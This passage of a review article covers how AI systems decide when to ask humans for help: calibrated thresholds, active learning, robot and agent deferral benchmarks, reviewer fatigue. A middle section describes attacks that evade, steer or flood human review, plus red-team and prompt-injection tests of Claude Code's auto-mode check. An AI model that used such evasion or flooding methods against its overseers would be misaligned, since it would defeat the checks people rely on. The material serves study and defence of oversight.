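Suppose an operator has 999 calibration images and wants the set of labels to contain the right one 90% of the time. For each image, the operator computes a value, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The 900th smallest value becomes the cut-off. For a new image, the set contains every label whose value is no higher than the cut-off. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the value for its correct label is equally likely to fall at any of 1,000 positions in the ranking, so it has at least a 90%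 chance of being within the cut-off. This works even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, though a poor model will produce large sets. A system can then ask a person whenever the set contains more than one label, as some robots do.

The 90% is an average over all inputs, so if 5% of patients have unusual anatomy, the set could be wrong for all of them and still meet the target.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a related method for systems that either give one answer or abstain. The operator chooses a maximum error rate and a list of possible thresholds. For each threshold, the method counts the errors among the calibration answers it would accept, then adds a margin for chance variation. It selects the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the error rate plus the margin within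 the maximum. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that it cannot meet the maximum error rate.

One version of the margin is

√( log(1/γ) / 2n )

where n is the number of accepted answers and γ is the allowed chance of failure, divided by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds and a 5% chance of failure overall, γ is 0.0025. If a threshold accepts 2,000 calibration answers and 3% are wrong, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the method can guarantee an error rate of 6.9% but not 5%. With 10,000 accepted answers it could guarantee 4.7%.

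Strict targets require a lot of labelled data. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, this formula requires about 30,000 accepted answers with no errors. Dong and Shinnou also offer an exact version of the margin, which requires about 600.

### When the source of inputs changes

Both guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. Novel inputs break that assumption, so neither guarantee covers the inputs a novelty detector is meant to catch.

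Suppose a hospital certifies a threshold at a 5% error rate, then starts receiving scans from a new clinic. The system accepts many of the new scans with high confidence but gets 40% of those wrong. If they make up a tenth of the accepted cases, the overall error rate is 8.5%. The certified rate is still 5%, and the calculation behind it would not reveal the change. The hospital could recalibrate with labelled scans from the new clinic, but only after someone noticed that they were different.

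Calibrating a novelty score has the same limitation. If an operator scores 999 familiar inputs and has the system ask only about new inputs that score above the 950th-lowest, the system will ask about at most 5% of familiar inputs on average. This guarantees a limit on needless queries but doesn't show how many novel inputs will score above the threshold, because the calibration data included none.

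## Experiments with learners, robots and agents that ask under a budget

A novelty score can separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones and still waste a reviewer's time if the answers don't change what the system does. Researchers therefore let a system ask a limited number of questions and measure how much it improves. The most informative comparison is with a system that asks equally often but at random. Random asking needs no computation and covers each kind of input in proportion to how common it is, and few strategies reliably do better.

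### Choosing examples to label

Active-learning experiments usually start from a dataset that already has labels. The researchers hide most of the labels and train a model on the rest. A query strategy then picks a batch of examples, the researchers reveal those labels and retrain the model, and the cycle repeats. The main strategies are:

- Uncertainty sampling picks the examples the model is least sure about. These may be the ones with the lowest top probability, the highest entropy, or the smallest margin between the two most likely answers.
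- Query by committee trains several models and picks the examples on which they disagree most. A cheaper version called BALD runs one network many times, with different parts switched off at random, and measures how much the runs disagree.
- Diversity sampling picks examples unlike those that already have labels. One such method, Core-Set, tries to leave no unlabelled example far from a labelled one.

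Suppose a bank can pay a clerk to label 500 of its 50,000 scanned cheques. Uncertainty sampling might use all 500 labels on one customer's unusual sevens. Diversity sampling would cover many customers, but might include plenty of cheques that the program already reads well.

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) reports that active learning has made each label about ten times as useful on tasks such as topic classification and object recognition. Results elsewhere are less consistent. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that Kholghi and colleagues compared seven strategies for labelling environmental sound recordings, and all but margin sampling beat random sampling at least once. Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag found that a strategy based purely on diversity needed as many labels as random sampling.

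Some reported gains may also be due to chance. According to the review, the performance of random sampling varies by as much as 13% between studies that used the same dataset and settings. A strategy that beats a single random run by 5% may therefore be no better than random sampling, so researchers need to repeat the random baseline several times.

### Outliers that a model cannot learn

Karamcheti and colleagues tested eight methods for choosing which examples to label in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. They used five models and four datasets, the largest with 900,000 examples to choose from. The active learning methods generally did no better than random sampling, and sometimes did worse, even on a small dataset where every answer was one of 20 sports.

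To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on all the data and tracked the probability it gave to each correct answer. For 25–30% of the examples, it stayed low throughout training. Many of these questions required the model to read words in the picture or know what the symbol on a car stood for. Others were too vague, such as one asking what was on a shelf that held several objects. The researchers call such groups of examples collective outliers, because they resemble one another but differ from the rest of the data.

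All three kinds of strategy tend to select these outliers. The model's uncertainty about them stays high because it cannot learn them, and repeated runs often give different predictions for them. Core-Set keeps picking them because the model never learns to represent them well. Random sampling picks them only in proportion to their number, so it uses more of its early budget on examples that the model can learn.

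When the researchers removed half of the examples, mostly outliers, active learning needed as little as a third to a half as many labels as random sampling. Removing only 10% helped much less. This confirmed the cause but did not provide a practical remedy, because the researchers had needed labels for the whole dataset to identify the outliers. One possible solution is to train a separate classifier to recognise such examples and leave them out. Zhu's abstaining algorithm does something similar in theory for inputs whose labels are nearly random.

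In a deployed system, asking about an outlier can prevent an error on that input even if the model learns nothing from the answer.

### Choosing preferences for language models

Developers often train language models on preferences, which they collect by having an annotator mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares random pairs of responses with pairs chosen by an active method. The method selects the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in quality.

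Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did help in one fragile case, when a small model, Gemma-2B, was trained to be harmless. Random selection sometimes lowered the model's average score on standard benchmarks of general ability by about 10 or 12 points, depending on which model served as the annotator, while active selection kept the score almost unchanged.

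Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found much larger benefits. They collected responses from 30 language models. A reward model, which predicts how good a response is, estimated the quality of each one and how uncertain that estimate was. Two new methods then selected pairs of responses that might differ greatly in quality. Models trained on the resulting data did as well as or better than models trained on data from conventional methods, with as little as one-sixth of the annotations. The new methods also did better than one that simply selected the most uncertain pairs.

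Since Oh and colleagues also favoured pairs with large predicted differences, this preference alone does not explain the better results. The source of the responses may matter more. Oh and colleagues drew every response from the small model they were training, and suggest that random pairs from such a source are already informative. Melikidze and colleagues used models of very different abilities, which gave a selection method a wider range of responses to choose from. Both groups used other models as annotators, so neither experiment measured whether selection saved human time.

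### Robots with a target rate of interventions

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that learns by copying a person and hands over control when it needs help. It computes two scores at every step. The novelty score measures disagreement among several versions of the robot's control policy, each trained on a different sample of the person's actions. The risk score is one minus the estimated chance of completing the task. Risk can be high even in a familiar situation if it requires precision, such as lining up a ring with a peg.

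The supervisor chooses a target rate of interventions, such as 1% of steps. The program then sets each threshold so that 1% of the scores from all the states the robot has already visited lie above it. To avoid frequent switching, the condition for returning control is stricter. The robot takes over again only when its risk falls below the median and its proposed actions are close to the person's.

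In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Novelty and risk were each meant to trigger a switch to the person on 1% of steps. Novelty did so on 1.15% and risk on 0.79%, so together they produced nearly twice as many interventions as the supervisor might have expected.

The table compares ThriftyDAgger with earlier methods. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger ask when they predict that the robot's action would differ from the person's. With HG-DAgger, the person watches constantly and decides when to take over.

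| Method | Success alone, after training | Success with help | Human actions per successful attempt with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations only | 24/100 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 17/20 | 19.5 |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 11/20 | 12.6 |
| HG-DAgger | 57/100 | 20/20 | 17.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49/100 | 12/20 | 2.5 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49/100 | 18/20 | 9.8 |
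| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 20/20 | 21.3 |

Both scores contributed to the result, but better timing may not explain all of ThriftyDAgger's lead. The robot also had more to learn from, because ThriftyDAgger collected about 44 human actions in successful training attempts, compared with 20 for HG-DAgger. The experiments did not include a robot that asked at random, which would have helped to separate the effect of timing from the effect of more data.

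The target rate limits how often the person takes control, but not for how long, so a 1% target can take up much more than 1% of a supervisor's time. In successful attempts with help, the person performed about 21 of 106 actions, or 20%.

The method also worked on a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs. It succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help. HG-DAgger succeeded in 10 of 15 alone and also in all 15 with help.

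Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 with the next best methods. The participants also had more time for the game and found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21.

### Robots that ask when several actions remain plausible

A robot may also need help because its instructions are ambiguous. For example, a person might tell it to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method called KnowNo for such cases:

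1. A language model lists four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option a probability.
3. The program discards options below a cut-off, which it sets by conformal prediction from 400 scenarios with known answers.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose among them.

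For a task with several steps, the program calibrates on the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

The researchers tested KnowNo on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the robot knew. The other handled objects in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, a method that adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a target.

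| Task | Method | Task success | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | No help | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 76% | 67% of scenarios |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 75% | 81% of scenarios |
| Kitchen | No help | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set to reach about the same success rate, but in the sorting task the robot still asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

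Ren and colleagues did not compare KnowNo with random asking, but their kitchen results allow a rough estimate. Without help, the robot chose a correct plan in 62% of scenarios. If it had asked for help in a random 67% of scenarios and always received the right action, it would have had a correct plan in about 87% (67% + 33% × 62%), the same as KnowNo. This estimate favours random asking because it lets the person suggest any action, while KnowNo's user normally chooses from a short list and stops the robot if the right action is missing. Even so, the kitchen results are not evidence that KnowNo chose better moments to ask.

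KnowNo lets the operator set a target success rate and maintain it with different language models. In a test without the physical robot, GPT-3.5 achieved the same rate of correct plans as the original model, but the system had to ask for help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%. A weaker model therefore takes more of the person's time. The guarantee assumes, as usual, that new scenarios come from the same source as the calibration data. It also assumes that the person answers faithfully.

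### An agent that asks after its mistake

The proofs by Plaut and colleagues assume that an agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this assumption in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent jumped over it and kept running right. This is called goal misgeneralization because the agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

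The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent could ask it for an action at any step. Some triggers for asking used the first agent's uncertainty about its next action. Others used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns a compact region containing the training data and flags inputs outside it. The detector received either the image on the screen or the agent's internal features. The researchers compared all the triggers at equal query rates over 1,000 levels.

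The agent did better with every trigger than with no help, but asking at random worked clearly better than the uncertainty triggers and about as well as the novelty detectors. With the uncertainty triggers, the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Random requests came throughout the level, so the mentor could guide the agent towards the coin before it went past.

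The researchers got much better results by training two further policies on the test levels, with the mentor available, to decide which agent should act at each step. Both did far better than random asking, and better than the mentor playing alone. The policy given the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the first agent's internal features ignored the coin and tended to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

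This suggests the agent's features did not represent the coin. During training, the agent could earn every reward by running right, so it did not need to recognise coins. A distance check using those features would probably have treated a level with a misplaced coin as familiar.

### Triggers compared across 19 environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this comparison to 19 environments spanning grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, also requires the agent to decide when to take control back from the expert. The agent learns its original tasks alone and has access to the expert only on changed or harder ones. Its score is its reward minus a penalty for each step under the expert's control, combined over a range of penalty sizes.

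The researchers had to choose a threshold without access to the expert, so they simulated the consultations on the original tasks. A deliberately weakened agent asked for help, and the fully trained agent acted as the expert. The researchers used the same simulation to choose the best rate for random asking.

The comparison covered 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random at a tuned rate beat more complicated methods in several. Triggers based on the agent's confidence in its actions did significantly better than Deep SVDD, a novelty detector, in 10 of the 19 environments. In CoinRun, by contrast, the novelty detectors had done somewhat better than the uncertainty triggers. An operator therefore cannot assume that a trigger that worked in one environment will work in another.

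Danesh and colleagues also looked for the source of the remaining errors. Choosing thresholds with perfect knowledge of test performance made little difference in most environments, but replacing the simple triggers with neural networks trained on the test tasks brought large improvements in 10 of the 19. A rule that compares a single score with a threshold was therefore often too simple, even with a well-chosen threshold. As in CoinRun, these networks generally did better when they saw the environment directly than when they relied on the agent's internal features.

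### Language-model agents that have to notice what is missing

A language-model agent has to work out what to ask as well as when. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, human annotators removed or muddled three to five pieces of essential information. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database did not specify how short a stop had to be. Most of the gaps became apparent only after the agent started work.

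The agent could ask a simulated person questions. Another language model checked whether each question was about one of the gaps and, if so, returned the missing information. Otherwise it replied that the question was irrelevant. Random asking has no obvious equivalent here, because a random question would hardly ever be about a gap.

The table gives results for the 150 database tasks. A model passed a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

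| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The same models passed 67–85% of the software tasks with full information but only 1–9% when they had to ask. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

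Pass rates fell so far partly because the agent had to resolve every gap in a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time. The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, therefore measures the questions themselves, using the harmonic mean of the share of gaps resolved and the share of questions that were relevant. An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

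Reinforcement learning with a reward based on this score improved a 32-billion-parameter model's questions and its pass rate. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other, which suggests the model had learned more than a list of typical gaps.

A later test, *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), gave agents a spending limit and a choice between cheap sources of information and expensive research tools. On 115 tasks that required the expensive tools, GPT-5.4 rarely used them even when its budget allowed it. On 72 tasks that could be solved with cheap evidence, all three models tested spent more as their budgets grew. The expensive option was a tool rather than a person, but an agent given a larger budget for consulting a human could similarly leave needed help unused and make unnecessary requests.

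*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) sets a budget for optional questions in a conversation, but exempts steps that policy requires, such as getting approval for a consequential action. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes two errors that coding agents make when something outside their control blocks a repair. An agent may keep trying after it has enough evidence that it cannot succeed, or hand over a problem that it could still have solved.

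Other researchers try to measure the value of each question. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a solver calculates how much each missing fact could change the best decision, so the benchmark can distinguish useful questions from merely relevant ones. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats a person's attention as limited, so its policies also decide which agent's question the person answers. Its agents choose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date. Before asking, they can search documents for the date or do parts of the task that don't depend on it.

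### Simulated experts and chosen novelty

People helped in the ThriftyDAgger experiments, but most of the other experts were existing labels, trained agents, scripts or language models. Like the mentor in the proofs, these usually answer at once and never tire, and in many tests they are correct by design. YRC-Bench applies the same penalty to each step of help within a run, however much the expert has already done. The measured benefits are therefore likely to be higher than those of asking a busy person.

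The researchers also chose what would be unfamiliar and how often it would appear. Every HiL-Bench task had at least three gaps, so an agent always had something to ask about. If gaps were rare, needless questions about complete requests could easily outnumber useful ones, as false alarms do with novelty detectors.

Because Trinh and colleagues had moved the coin themselves, they knew where to look and could see that their CoinRun agent asked too late. An operator whose system fails to ask about an unexpected change has no record of what changed.

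## Inputs designed to avoid or flood human review

When Trinh and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, they were not trying to fool the agent's triggers. A forger who knows that a bank's cheque reader sends unusual cheques to a clerk does have a reason to make a forged cheque look ordinary. Someone attacking a system that defers to people can have three aims:

- Evasion makes a harmful input look familiar, so that the system acts on it without asking.
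- Steering sends a decision to whichever program or person is worse at it.
- Flooding causes so many queries that reviewers fall behind or stop reading carefully.

An attacker can often avoid or flood human review without changing the system's answers. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) showed that small changes to an image can make a classifier's confidence misleading without changing its predictions, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would not notice. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes overconfidence attacks from underconfidence attacks, which can make every prediction look unreliable until people disregard the system.

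Lowering a model's confidence seems easier than raising it. In experiments for *Calibration Attacks* (2024), lowering an image classifier's confidence by 10% took notably fewer attempts than raising it by 10%. But flooding reviewers takes many low-confidence inputs, while a successful evasion takes only one input.

### Why a distance check misses small changes

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed, usually too slightly for a person to notice, in a way that alters a network's output. Suppose someone slightly alters a photograph of a stop sign so that a driving system classifies it as a speed limit sign. If the system measures novelty by comparing pixels with past photographs, it will treat the altered photograph as familiar because it is very close to those of ordinary stop signs. The system therefore doesn't consult a human, and the car doesn't stop.

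Plaut and colleagues' stricter check would compare the altered sign only with past speed limit signs, since the system is about to treat it as one, and it may look quite different from them. But engineers usually compare a network's features instead of pixels, and an attacker who can fool the network can move the stop sign's features close to those of speed limit signs. Two inputs that count as neighbours then need different actions, which breaks the local generalization assumption behind the safety guarantee. Collecting more photographs of speed limit signs doesn't help, because it only gives the altered sign more neighbours.

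### How well robust detectors work

Researchers have tried to build novelty detectors that withstand such changes. Early methods, such as ALOE and ATOM, trained the network on altered images, which takes a lot of computation and can make the network perform worse on unaltered ones. *HALO* (2025) adds a term to the training loss to improve this trade-off. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also uses adversarial training, and criticises earlier detectors for treating altered versions of familiar images as novel. If a detector does this, an attacker can easily flood the reviewers with altered familiar images.

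*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes ROSS, a method that works with an already trained classifier. ROSS makes 25 copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and computes an existing novelty score for every copy. It then takes the median score and measures how much the scores vary, because scores for novel images tend to be less stable. Images that already look familiar get a bonus for stability.

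The table gives the AUROC, in percent, when an attacker alters novel images to make them look familiar. The attacker can change each pixel's brightness by 2, 4 or 8 steps on a 255-step scale. PRO is an earlier method that measures how easily small changes lower the classifier's confidence.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 2 steps | CIFAR-10, 4 steps | CIFAR-10, 8 steps | CIFAR-100, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
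| Maximum softmax probability | 57.8 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| PRO | 74.9 | 47.6 | 19.6 | 9.3 |
| ROSS | 81.0 | 74.6 | 58.8 | 44.7 |

An AUROC of 3.8% means that an altered novel image looks more familiar than a familiar one about 96% of the time. ROSS does much better, but its 58.8% is still not much better than guessing, and on CIFAR-100 it does worse than guessing. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images, the best version of ROSS also accepted 82% of novel images altered by up to 8 steps.

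ROSS works about equally well when the attacker instead makes familiar images look novel. At 8 steps on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 59.1%, compared with 27.9% for the softmax score.

More noise reduces the detector's performance on ordinary inputs. In a version of ROSS based on a different score, light noise gave an AUROC of 91.2% on unaltered images but only 18.9% under the strongest attack. Medium noise gave 84.7% and 54.3%. Heavy noise gave 58.8% and 50.5%, so the detector was nearly useless even without an attacker. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that detectors with adversarial training may do better against strong attacks.

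### Attacks that leave the system confident

Operators of AI agents sometimes use a small model to decide whether to allow a message or an action, and send its least confident decisions to a person. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *One Word Opens the Gate*, tested whether this catches attacks on seven open-weight models. Across 1,410 decisions that attacks had reversed, the model's probability was on average 14.9 percentage points from an even split before the attack and 15.1 points afterwards, so the models were just as confident in the wrong decisions as they had been in the right ones.

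The table shows the share of harmful messages that the models allowed under attack, assuming the reviewer makes no mistakes. The figures for random review are calculated from the share with no review.

| Decisions sent for review | Least confident reviewed | Random review | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 54% | 54% | 41% |
| 19% | 47% | 49% | 23% |
| 46% | 25% | 32% | 0% |

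A reviewer with time for a tenth of the decisions would do about as well by picking them at random. Even without an attack, the models were only 36% to 72% accurate on these tasks and allowed many harmful messages. A stronger model might make fewer of these errors, but the problem with confidence could remain. An attack most easily reverses decisions that were close to an even split beforehand, but the operator sees only the model's confidence after the attack.

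### Steering decisions to a weaker expert

Some systems choose among several experts. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on the rule that chooses who answers. They assumed that an attack changed only this choice, not the experts' answers. An attacker might do this for money. For example, if a medical system pays specialists per case, an attacker working with one of them could send that specialist more cases.

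In the main experiment, a program and three simulated experts classified CIFAR-100 photographs. Two experts were good at many categories, and the third was good at only a few. The attacker knew which expert was weak. The table compares an ordinary deferral rule with SARD, the researchers' defence.

| Condition | Accuracy with ordinary rule | Accuracy with SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
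| Attack that causes any bad choice | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Steering to the first strong expert | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Steering to the second strong expert | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Steering to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

With the ordinary rule, the system kept less than a quarter of its accuracy when the attacker aimed for any bad choice, even though the program and experts were as good as before.

SARD trains the rule with an extra penalty:

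loss = ordinary deferral loss + ν × largest change in the rule's scores

The second term is the largest change an attacker could cause by altering the input within a fixed limit. A larger ν makes the rule steadier but may make it worse at choosing the right expert. The theoretical guarantee is consistency, as with the surrogate losses for ordinary deferral, but against an attacker who stays within the limit. It does not certify that any particular decision is safe or cover alterations beyond the limit.

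SARD lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs by 5.8 percentage points. Based on the figures in the table, it gives higher overall accuracy only if attackers steer more than about 10% of inputs to the weak expert, or cause any bad choice on more than about 15% of inputs. It could still be worthwhile below those rates if attackers target the inputs where errors do the most harm.

In the other two experiments, SARD performed closer to the ordinary rule when there was no attack. In predicting house prices, both had an error of 0.17 without an attack. Under attack, SARD's error rose to at most 0.18, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary rule. In object detection, SARD scored 43.9 without an attack, compared with 44.4 for the ordinary rule, and stayed at 39 or above under attacks that cut the ordinary rule's score to as little as 9.7. None of the experts in these experiments was human.

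### Flooding the reviewer

An attacker can also send the reviewer many harmless actions before a harmful one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated this with a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 reviews. After that, each review makes the reviewer 2 percentage points more likely to approve a malicious action, up to 80%.

One guard sent 88% of harmless actions for review. The reviewer's capacity ran out after the attacker added about 28 harmless actions, and with 50, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. Another guard sent only 26% for review, and the reviewer's capacity lasted until the attacker had added about 100. With 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against either guard. The simulation assumes this fatigue curve, so the exact numbers don't describe real people. The figures also leave out the additional dangerous actions that the second guard allows without review.

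*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The operator can also insert known failures among the requests to check whether reviewers still catch them.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that hiring alone cannot keep up with requests that grow by a constant percentage. Suppose a company receives 100 requests a month, growing by 10% each month, and its reviewers can handle 200 a month, with capacity growing by 20 each month. Requests overtake capacity in month 19. Doubling the initial capacity to 400 delays this only until month 23, while halving the growth rate of requests to 5% delays it until month 52. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore proposes limiting the load that reaches reviewers.

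A limit on the review queue protects the reviewer's attention, but an attacker who fills the queue can keep out everyone else's requests. Separate limits for each user or agent reduce this problem unless the attacker controls many accounts.

### Outside tests of Claude Code's auto mode

In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an automated check rather than the user decides whether most actions can go ahead. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to find ones that the check missed. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

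That figure combines attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic and attacks Anthropic never saw. On the unseen attacks, the check now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on unseen attacks also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the figures are not estimates for ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot for developing its testing methods and gives no miss rates.

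Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automated check.

The zero is weak evidence that the check works, because even without it the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if three models faced 720 each. The attacks had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test does not show how well an attacker could do by adapting to the newer models or to auto mode. The test also left out the safeguards built into the companies' own browser extensions.

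Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security blogger wunderwuzzi (2026), reported that a targeted attack succeeded 60–80% of the time against Opus 5 in auto mode. The sample was small, but even a few successes show that the zero success rate does not hold for every attack. Repeated attempts also matter. The Decoder reported that in a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

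### Random review and hard rules

An attacker cannot design an input to avoid random review, because the choice of what to review doesn't depend on the input. But a reviewer who reads a random 10% of inputs misses 90% of attacks. The chance of catching at least one attempt rises to 65% if the attacker has to try ten times. Random review is therefore more useful against fraud that an attacker repeats than against a single command that wipes a database.

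Flooding can also weaken random review. If a reviewer reads 40 of 1,000 inputs a day, each has a 4% chance of review. An attacker who adds 9,000 harmless inputs lowers that chance to 0.4%. Reviewing a fixed percentage instead keeps the chance at 4% but raises the workload to 400 inputs a day.

A hard rule blocks certain actions, or always sends them to a person, whatever the novelty score. Azizi and colleagues wrote simple code that applied six security policies to facts such as the address an agent was sending data to. Because the benchmark stated every relevant fact, the code was right in every case, including under attacks that fooled the models. Nobody could write such a rule to recognise every manipulative message.

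Rules and automated checks can work together. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, block the most dangerous commands outright and leave the rest to auto mode's automated check. Anthropic designed that check never to approve some kinds of action, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. This protection is weaker than an outright block because the check first has to recognise what the action does.

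A badly chosen rule can exempt actions that need checking. Before Apollo's work, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. A fixed rule exempted edits to files within the project, so 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the check. Overall, auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions it should have blocked. The exemption was only part of the problem, because even among the actions it examined, the check missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked. These tasks contained no attacks, but an attacker could use the same exemption.

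Limiting what an agent can reach can limit the harm from an attack even if nobody recognises it. wunderwuzzi recommends running agents in an isolated environment and monitoring them. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection result and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. An agent without access to customer records cannot leak them, however familiar the request looks. It also cannot do work that requires those records, so the operator still has to decide which agents get access and who reviews how they use it.

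## Controlled experiments on the people who answer

Simulations of flooding have to assume how quickly a reviewer tires. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how real people's performance changes, and their experiments separate two problems that are easy to confuse: answering many queries in a row tires a reviewer, and even a fresh reviewer tends to miss the rare harmful query when nearly every query is harmless.

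If a coding agent asks for approval 300 times a day and 30 of the requests are dangerous, the reviewer needs a shorter queue. If the agent asks ten times a day and makes one dangerous request a year, nobody gets tired, but the reviewer will approve thousands of harmless requests before the dangerous one arrives, and shortening the queue further wouldn't help.

### Attention over a long watch

Radar operators in the Second World War had to watch a screen for hours to catch occasional signals. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth imitated the job with a pointer that moved around a dial in small jumps, about one a second. People watched it for up to two hours and reported each double jump. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half hour.

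Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, it typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though its cause is still disputed.

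*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews ways to reduce the decline in people's performance as they keep watch over time. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could shrink or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second breaks every five minutes markedly reduced it. A company that wants careful reviewers should therefore schedule breaks instead of sending reminders.

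*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that vanish, while a medical image stays on the screen until the doctor moves on. A permission prompt also stays, so a reviewer who looks away can still read it afterwards, unlike a radar operator, who can lose a signal for good by looking away for two seconds. The classic vigilance experiments may therefore overstate how much a long session harms the work of reviewing prompts.

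### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

A falling detection rate has several possible explanations. In signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, a reviewer forms an impression of how dangerous a command is and blocks the command if that impression exceeds a cut-off. Dangerous commands seem more dangerous on average than harmless ones, but the two ranges of impressions overlap.

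Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two ranges, measured in standard deviations. The decision criterion is the cut-off. If both ranges follow bell curves of equal width,

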